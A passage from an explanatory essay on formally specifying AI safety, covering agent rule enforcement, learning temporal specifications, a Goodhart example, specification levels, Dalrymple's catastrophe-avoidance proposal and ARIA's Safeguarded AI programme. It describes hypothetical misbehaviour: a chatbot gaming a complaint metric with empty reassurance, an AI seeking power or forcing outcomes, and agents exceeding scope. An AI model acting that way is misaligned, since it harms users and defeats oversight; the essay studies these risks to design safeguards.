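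AgentSpec used OpenAI's o1 to write rules for its three kinds of agent. The rules caught 87% of risky programs that o1 hadn't seen and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For household tasks, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of hazards caught). But it also says the rules stopped 95.56% of the risky cases, which would make that figure the recall, so it is unclear how many hazards the rules missed.

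Some of the mistaken rules were too broad and others too narrow. One rule banned pouring altogether, so the agent couldn't water a plant. Another was meant to protect important system files but covered only the files named in the examples. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Experts make such mistakes too. In Kamath and colleagues' paper, the shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. They call their formula a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking whose card it is. Wang and Wei turn deadlines into a countdown that, as printed, reports a violation one step late, so a car that has to stop within two steps gets three.

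A program that enforces the wrong formula will report that everything is in order while the agent does what the user wanted to prevent.

### Asking the user about examples

A user who can't read temporal logic may still be able to say whether a particular run is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such answers to find the right formula. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It takes one as its hypothesis, picks another, and searches for a run that satisfies only one of the two. The user's verdict on this run eliminates one of them and often many other formulas. If no such run exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the second formula without asking the user.

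In Roy and Huang's example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the program's hypothesis is that every pickup has a delivery at some later step. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which refutes the hypothesis.

The same method would expose the first mistake in the draft rule for sending. The draft forbids a run in which nothing happens, while the version that lets the agent never send anything allows it. Once the user accepts that run, the draft is ruled out. Asking her about a run with one approval followed by two messages would then show whether she wants to approve each message separately.

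But the method can't correct a poor choice of events. If the only events are "approve" and "send", approving the build log and then sending it produces the same sequence of events as approving the build log and then sending the customer list. No question can separate the two runs until the designer makes the events identify the message.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas with a simulated user who never makes a mistake. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival, it always found a formula equivalent to the right one. For the 20 formulas where any sequence of events was possible, it needed 16.2 labelled runs on average, including 10 at the start. For the other 16, set in simulated environments, it needed 12.5. It considered up to 5.1 million formulas in the largest searches.

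The user can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". When the program used hints to narrow the search, correct ones let it succeed with up to 16% fewer answers, but wrong ones reduced its success rate to between 54% and 74%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to try first. Roy and Huang assume that something else, such as a language model, has already translated the hints into logic, so translation errors could mislead the search just as wrong hints do.

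Comparing all the rivals was important. When the program considered only three in each round, it ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs in the simulated environments. Testing each of these formulas on 60 random runs caught only 3 of the 135, because the wrong formulas gave different results from the right ones only on rare runs. A formula for an agent's scope could likewise pass many ordinary tests and fail on a rare run that matters.

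Formula size is the main obstacle. The largest formulas in the tests have 7 symbols by Roy and Huang's count. Raising the search limit from 8 symbols to 9 increased the search time for one such formula to 70 seconds and the number of candidates to 31 million. The revised rule for sending has 17 symbols as written above, even for a single message, so a designer would probably have to learn it in parts. Roy and Huang also leave tests with real users, who sometimes give wrong answers, to future work.

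### From tool calls to effects in the world

Even if the formula is right and the program enforces it perfectly, the guarantee covers only the calls the program can observe. To conclude that no file outside the project changes, the designer must also assume that every such change comes from a call the program recognises as making it. This assumption is part of the world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, and the enforcement program doesn't check it.

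When an agent runs commands, checking that a call is permitted often doesn't establish that its effects are within the agent's authorised scope. An agent may run the project's own tests, which seems to be within its scope, but the tests may delete records from a shared database. A check that looks only at the call would allow this. AgentSpec looks for risky patterns in a program's text before it runs, and acknowledges that tracking how data moves through the program would be more accurate. But no general method can determine everything a program will do from its text.

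Access rights are a better solution for the first half of the instruction. If the operating system lets the agent's programs write only to the project folder, any command that tries to change another file will fail. The operating system can also restrict network connections so that every outgoing message passes through one checkpoint. The rule about consent still needs a history, because the operating system has no record of what the user approved. If the content itself is secret, the designer also needs the kind of tracking that FIDES and CaMeL provide, since a permitted message may contain text from a confidential file.

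The assistant can't satisfy Agent-C's rule about orders by claiming that an order belongs to a customer, because the program looks up the owner in a database. The guarantee depends on the database being correct and on nothing changing between the check and the call.

Blocking an agent's calls also works only for rules that forbid something. The rule "Tell the user afterwards what you changed" requires an action, and a program that only blocks calls can't make the agent write an honest summary. If the rule sets a deadline, the program can at least detect a missing summary, or prevent the agent from doing anything else until it writes one.

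An agent can do a lot of damage within its authorised scope. If it deletes every file in the project and sends nothing, it has changed only project files and had no reason to ask for permission.

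## A chatbot that must never give harmful advice: specification in open-ended domains

A chatbot that only answers questions produces text, and any harm comes later, when somebody acts on that text. The chatbot makes no tool calls, so a program has no action to block. Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice to show how hard it can be to write a specification.

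### Effects, beliefs and borderline cases

A designer could define harmful advice by its effects, using a causal definition of harm like those in the medical case. The verifier then has to predict those effects. Suppose a user asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take for a headache, and the chatbot answers "two now and two more in four hours". Whether this answer causes harm depends on how healthy her liver is, what else she has taken today and whether the tablets are for her or her small son. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust definition of this kind would need a very detailed world model.

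The specification also has to replace "never" with a maximum probability of harm, because almost any advice has some chance of hurting someone. A chatbot that has ten million conversations a day could meet a limit of one in a million per conversation and still harm about ten people daily.

The designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then not have to predict the advice's effects in the world, but would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult if the system is a black box. Even with a perfect extraction method, a chatbot that wrongly believes a dangerous dose is safe would meet the requirement when it recommends that dose.

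Both versions still need a meaning for "harm", and people disagree about borderline cases. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives two medical examples: amputating a limb to save a life, and chemotherapy that prolongs a life while making it worse. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, requiring an AI never to lie or always to follow instructions raises similar problems.

### How a good proxy fails

A company that can't observe harm directly may measure a proxy that usually accompanies it, such as the number of complaints. Suppose the company's chatbot answers health questions in three ways, and the company sees only the complaints.

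| Way of answering | Share of replies | Users harmed per 1,000 | Complaints per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful advice | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty advice | 29.9% | 10 | 20 |
| Reassurance, whatever the symptoms | 0.1% | 40 | 1 |

Across these replies, the correlation between harm and complaints is 0.94, so complaints look like an excellent measure of harm. The company then trains the chatbot to minimise complaints, and it learns to reassure everyone, because users who later become seriously ill blame the illness rather than the chatbot. Complaints fall from 9.5 per 1,000 users to 1, while the number of users harmed rises from an average of 4.4 per 1,000 to 40.

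This is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Empty reassurance was too rare to affect the correlation much, but an optimiser searches for the behaviour with the lowest score, even if that behaviour is rare.

Replacing the target with a limit only partly helps. If the specification allows up to six complaints per 1,000, both careful advice and reassurance pass. If the company also rewards high user ratings, the chatbot may still learn to reassure everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system is good at optimising or planning.

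### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the chatbot.

| Level | Specification | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company releases it without one. |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences. | Testers read conversations and score them. |
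| 2 | A black-box AI interprets a text in ordinary language. | A second model decides whether each reply breaks the rule "Do not give harmful advice". |
| 3 | People write formulas for limited properties. | No reply recommends more than the listed maximum dose of a listed drug. |
| 4 | A logical formula contains neural networks as basic terms. | No reply recommends an adult dose for a child, where a network judges whether the patient is a child. |
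| 5 | An AI writes a specification in parts, and people audit every part. | An AI drafts thousands of rules about drugs, and pharmacists check them. |
| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties. | Experts define harmful advice in full. |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want, in all contexts. | Harmful advice is a small part of it. |

The rules for tool calls in the previous case are mostly at Level 3. A higher level isn't always a better choice, because the ranking assumes that each level is achieved. A company can enforce the dose rule today, but a failed attempt at Level 6 might permit things that the dose rule forbids.

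The scale also combines breadth and precision, which can conflict. The Level 2 rule covers every kind of harm, but nobody can prove how the second model will interpret it. The Level 3 rule is precise but irrelevant to a user who asks about her pension. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a medical adviser shows how hard it is to get both. Its specification, which requires "precise and effective treatment recommendations", is still written in ordinary words.

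### Learning the difficult parts

At Level 4, a designer writes the logical structure by hand and trains a network to recognise the concepts that she can't define. She might write

G(reply → ¬harmful(reply, user))

where "harmful" is a network trained on examples that doctors have labelled. An auditor can read the formula, and a program can enforce it. But the guarantee is about the network's output, so the network is another proxy.

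Suppose the network misses 1% of harmful replies. If the chatbot writes its drafts without regard to the network and a tenth of them are harmful, about one in 900 of the replies that get through is harmful. Now suppose the chatbot writes many drafts and, of those the network accepts, sends the one users will like best. If it writes 500 harmful drafts and the network's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%, and the chatbot will send a harmful draft if it is the accepted one users will like best.

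A designer could also learn the whole specification from data. In reward learning, a program infers a reward function from what people choose or approve. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three difficulties with this:

- Most kinds of data fit more than one reward function, even in unlimited quantities. If users approve of reassuring answers, they may value reassurance above health, or they may value health and wrongly think the answers are sound. More approvals of the same kind can't settle which.
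- Many methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences.
- People usually can't interpret the learned reward function, so they can't check it.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game between a person and an AI. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the AI does best by asking questions and accepting correction. A verifier could check that the AI benefits the person within the game, but the verifier's model of the game must include how the person's behaviour relates to her preferences, which brings back the second difficulty.

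### Asking for more than safety, or specifying the whole system

Some specifications are sufficient for safety without being necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention one that requires an AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn about it. A milder version for the chatbot would let it answer only with passages from doctor-approved leaflets.

The company would lose most of what makes a chatbot useful. The condition also isn't quite sufficient to prevent harm. A correct passage can be wrong for a particular user. A user with chest pain may also come to harm because no leaflet matches her question and the chatbot doesn't tell her to call an ambulance. Other proposals, such as making an AI accept being switched off, are meant only to make it safer, not to guarantee safety.

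Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can require that a car not hit one. Similarly, a hospital that uses a chatbot to help with prescriptions can require that its dispensing machine never release more than a patient's maximum dose, whatever the chatbot writes. This works because the machine controls what the patient receives, so it doesn't protect someone who follows the chatbot's advice at home using medicine she already has.

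Dalrymple and colleagues also list tasks that need no definition of harm, including building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware, so some of these guarantees would have to cover the hardware too.

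### Keeping several definitions

A designer who can't choose between definitions of harm can keep several and give each a probability. Suppose she gives 60% to physical injury alone, 30% to injury or serious distress, and 10% to injury, distress or financial loss. The chatbot is about to advise a user to put her savings into one company. The chance of harm is 0.1% under the first definition, 0.5% under the second and 8% under the third. The weighted average is

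0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.01%

so the reply meets a limit of 2%. A more cautious designer could require the reply to meet the limit under every definition with a probability of at least 5%. The reply then fails because of the third definition.

Nearly any reply is harmful under some definition that somebody holds, so if the designer grows more cautious and considers less and less probable definitions, the chatbot will eventually be unable to say anything. Neither calculation helps if her list omits the right definition, such as one that includes harm to people other than the user.

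Dalrymple and colleagues allow for distributions over both specifications and world models. Bayesian inference can supply the probabilities for world models by weighing each model by how well it explains the data. Exact calculation is usually intractable, but a neural network can learn to sample models roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and its estimates should improve with more training. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has described this approach in more detail. The aim is to give the system an upper bound on the probability of harm, which it would check before acting.

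By the paper's standard, however, an estimate that only converges eventually is a fairly weak guarantee. A separate scale for verifiers, from 0 to 10, puts such methods at Levels 6 and 7. Strong guarantees require at least Level 8, where the user knows how much the verifier has left unchecked after a finite time. A company that stops the calculation before it converges doesn't know how far off its answer is, just like the user of an algorithm that learns a temporal formula in the limit.

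### Specifying the absence of catastrophe

David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author, had earlier suggested a narrower target in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). Designers would specify the absence of a catastrophe instead of human values, perhaps with a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work on the harder question of values. The powerful AI would work in isolation, without talking to the public, and produce a plan or a small controller, together with a proof that the output satisfies the specification.

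The proposal includes several measures to stop the AI from seeking power as a way to meet its goal more reliably. The specification evaluates whole trajectories, including the AI's actions, so a good final state can't justify harmful means of reaching it. It also caps the score, for example at a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the AI gains nothing by taking control of the power grid to exceed that. Each plan runs for a limited time, which leaves little opportunity to use any power the AI acquires.

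A further term penalises a plan for making the world differ from how it would have gone without powerful AI. By itself, this gives the AI a reason to force events to go as predicted, much as the robot in an earlier case put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. To avoid this, Dalrymple models people by a wide range of possible behaviour, as the position paper later did. He argues that leaving people alone is then the best way to limit the largest possible divergence.

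Dalrymple concedes that the absence of catastrophe is still hard to specify. He thinks most of the work is connecting human concepts with the physical mechanisms that an AI can affect, and he expects AI systems of about human ability to do much of it.

A commenter objected that one catastrophe, AI-driven persuasion that makes people "effectively insane", seems impossible to specify without first solving the problem of values. A verifier would have to distinguish convincing someone of the truth from manipulating them. Dalrymple replied that the powerful AI would argue only about whether its controller meets the specification, never about what is good, and that the uncertainty about human behaviour would steer it away from propaganda. The whole mechanism depends on how divergence is defined, and the commenter reasonably asked how anyone would define it so that an AI could still do its job,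 since almost everything it does will have side effects on people.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, which backed his Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan had three parts: a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning systems that could use them; and applications such as balancing an energy grid. In April 2025, ARIA also had six teams studying how specifications could reflect social values and fit into effective governance.

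The second part was over by November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had been better than he expected, so he thought the necessary abilities would appear without a dedicated team. ARIA moved this work's £18 million to the tools. He also suggests that AI companies could train models on these tools, because a proof must cover every case, which makes it much harder to game than a set of tests. But a model that learns to prove that its output meets a faulty specification will still exploit the fault.

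ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had aimed to show a safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that international agreement on checking powerful AI through such a "gatekeeper" had become less likely.

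The new projects concern software and hardware. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight of them, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still building and testing its open-source toolkit. The finished work it reports includes a library of mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, which one team built after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry.

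Ammann still wants specifications that combine temporal logic with counterfactual queries, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. She expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the toolkit is meant to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. But the programme has moved away from the chatbot's problem, and its first applications are in an area where engineers can often state what a program should do.

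### Proofs and the physical world

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* attributes the two most substantive critiques to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, while the threats that matter are physical. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software has no bugs of a certain kind, but this doesn't prove that the lander will land. For a DNA synthesiser, a safety proof would need a model that predicts what a new sequence does inside a human body, and that model would need detailed data about the body.

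Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and allowing for the uncertainty. For the chatbot, the corresponding facts include what each user knows, believes and is likely to do next.

Dickson also says most advocates believe that proofs could effectively guarantee a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that a specification may include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a 0% rate. He is right about the position paper, but his reply addresses only the objection about a 0% failure rate. A proof that the probability of harm is at most 1% relies on the world model as much as a proof that harm never happens.

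Dickson also argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes. Ammann's thesis lists this among the programme's open problems, along with how to let outsiders check a proof without revealing sensitive information.

In the comments on Ammann's reply, one person asks how anyone would specify that an AI won't exploit human psychology. Another calls the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties ["risible"], and adds that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds relative to a world model, and monitoring can show that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching to a simpler backup system when that happens.

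### Does a theorem rule out specifying harm?

Young claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true answer to whether a case is harmful, and let Z be the information in the specification. The mutual information between them is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about O at the outset and H(O | Z) is what remains once we know Z. Young's theorem states that I(O; Z) is always less than H(O) if harm is "external" to the specification.

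The first step of the proof is that O, being external, contains information that Z lacks. The second is that a perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts the first. The proof therefore depends on what "external" means. If it means that Z doesn't determine O, then H(O | Z) is above 0 by definition and the theorem only repeats its assumption. If it means that somebody else decides what counts as harm, the theorem is false. Suppose a regulator defines a harmful reply as one that recommends more than the listed dose of a listed drug. The company can copy that definition exactly, and no uncertainty remains. The strict inequality also fails for a system that can't do anything harmful, such as a chatbot that only tells the time, because both sides are then 0.

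Young supports the theorem with a measure of ambiguity, the entropy of the meanings that people give to a word. The three definitions of harm above, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. He conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment if the entropy is above 0. But he infers from "O is uncertain" that "Z can't determine O", which doesn't follow. For example, the result of a coin toss is uncertain, but a written record of the result determines it.

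He also proposes measuring how well a specification works by the ratio I(O; Z) / H(O), which is higher for better aligned systems. As an example, we can compare two specifications for a chatbot when 10% of its possible replies are harmful, which makes H(O) 0.47 bits.

| Specification | Harmful replies allowed | Safe replies blocked | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 2 in 9 | 0.41 |
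| Permissive | 1 in 10 | None | 0.83 |

The permissive specification has the higher ratio, although only the cautious one prevents all the harm. A specification can have a low ratio simply because it blocks more than it needs to, so the theorem, even if sound, wouldn't rule out a sufficient condition for safety.

Young recommends systems that can operate safely with incomplete specifications, and suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm. He acknowledges that his framework treats harm as all or nothing and that others could challenge its assumptions. A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), repeats the claim of incompleteness and turns to safety limits that physical devices enforce whatever the software does.

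His argument does contain a practical warning, because filling in the table requires knowing which replies are truly harmful. A company has no list of those replies, so it can't show that its cautious specification excludes them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimise. A developer who trains a chatbot with rewards has to decide what to reward. A company that relies on rules in ordinary language avoids writing a formal specification but has to trust a model's interpretation of those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues thus defend formal specifications against the alternatives, but they do not show that anyone can write a good one for harm.

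It also leaves out an advantage of human judges, who can recognise kinds of harm that nobody thought of when writing the rules. In Dalrymple's 2023 proposal, people would look at the simulated consequences of a plan and report any safety property that the specification had missed. The AI would never train on their approval, so it would have no incentive to fool them.
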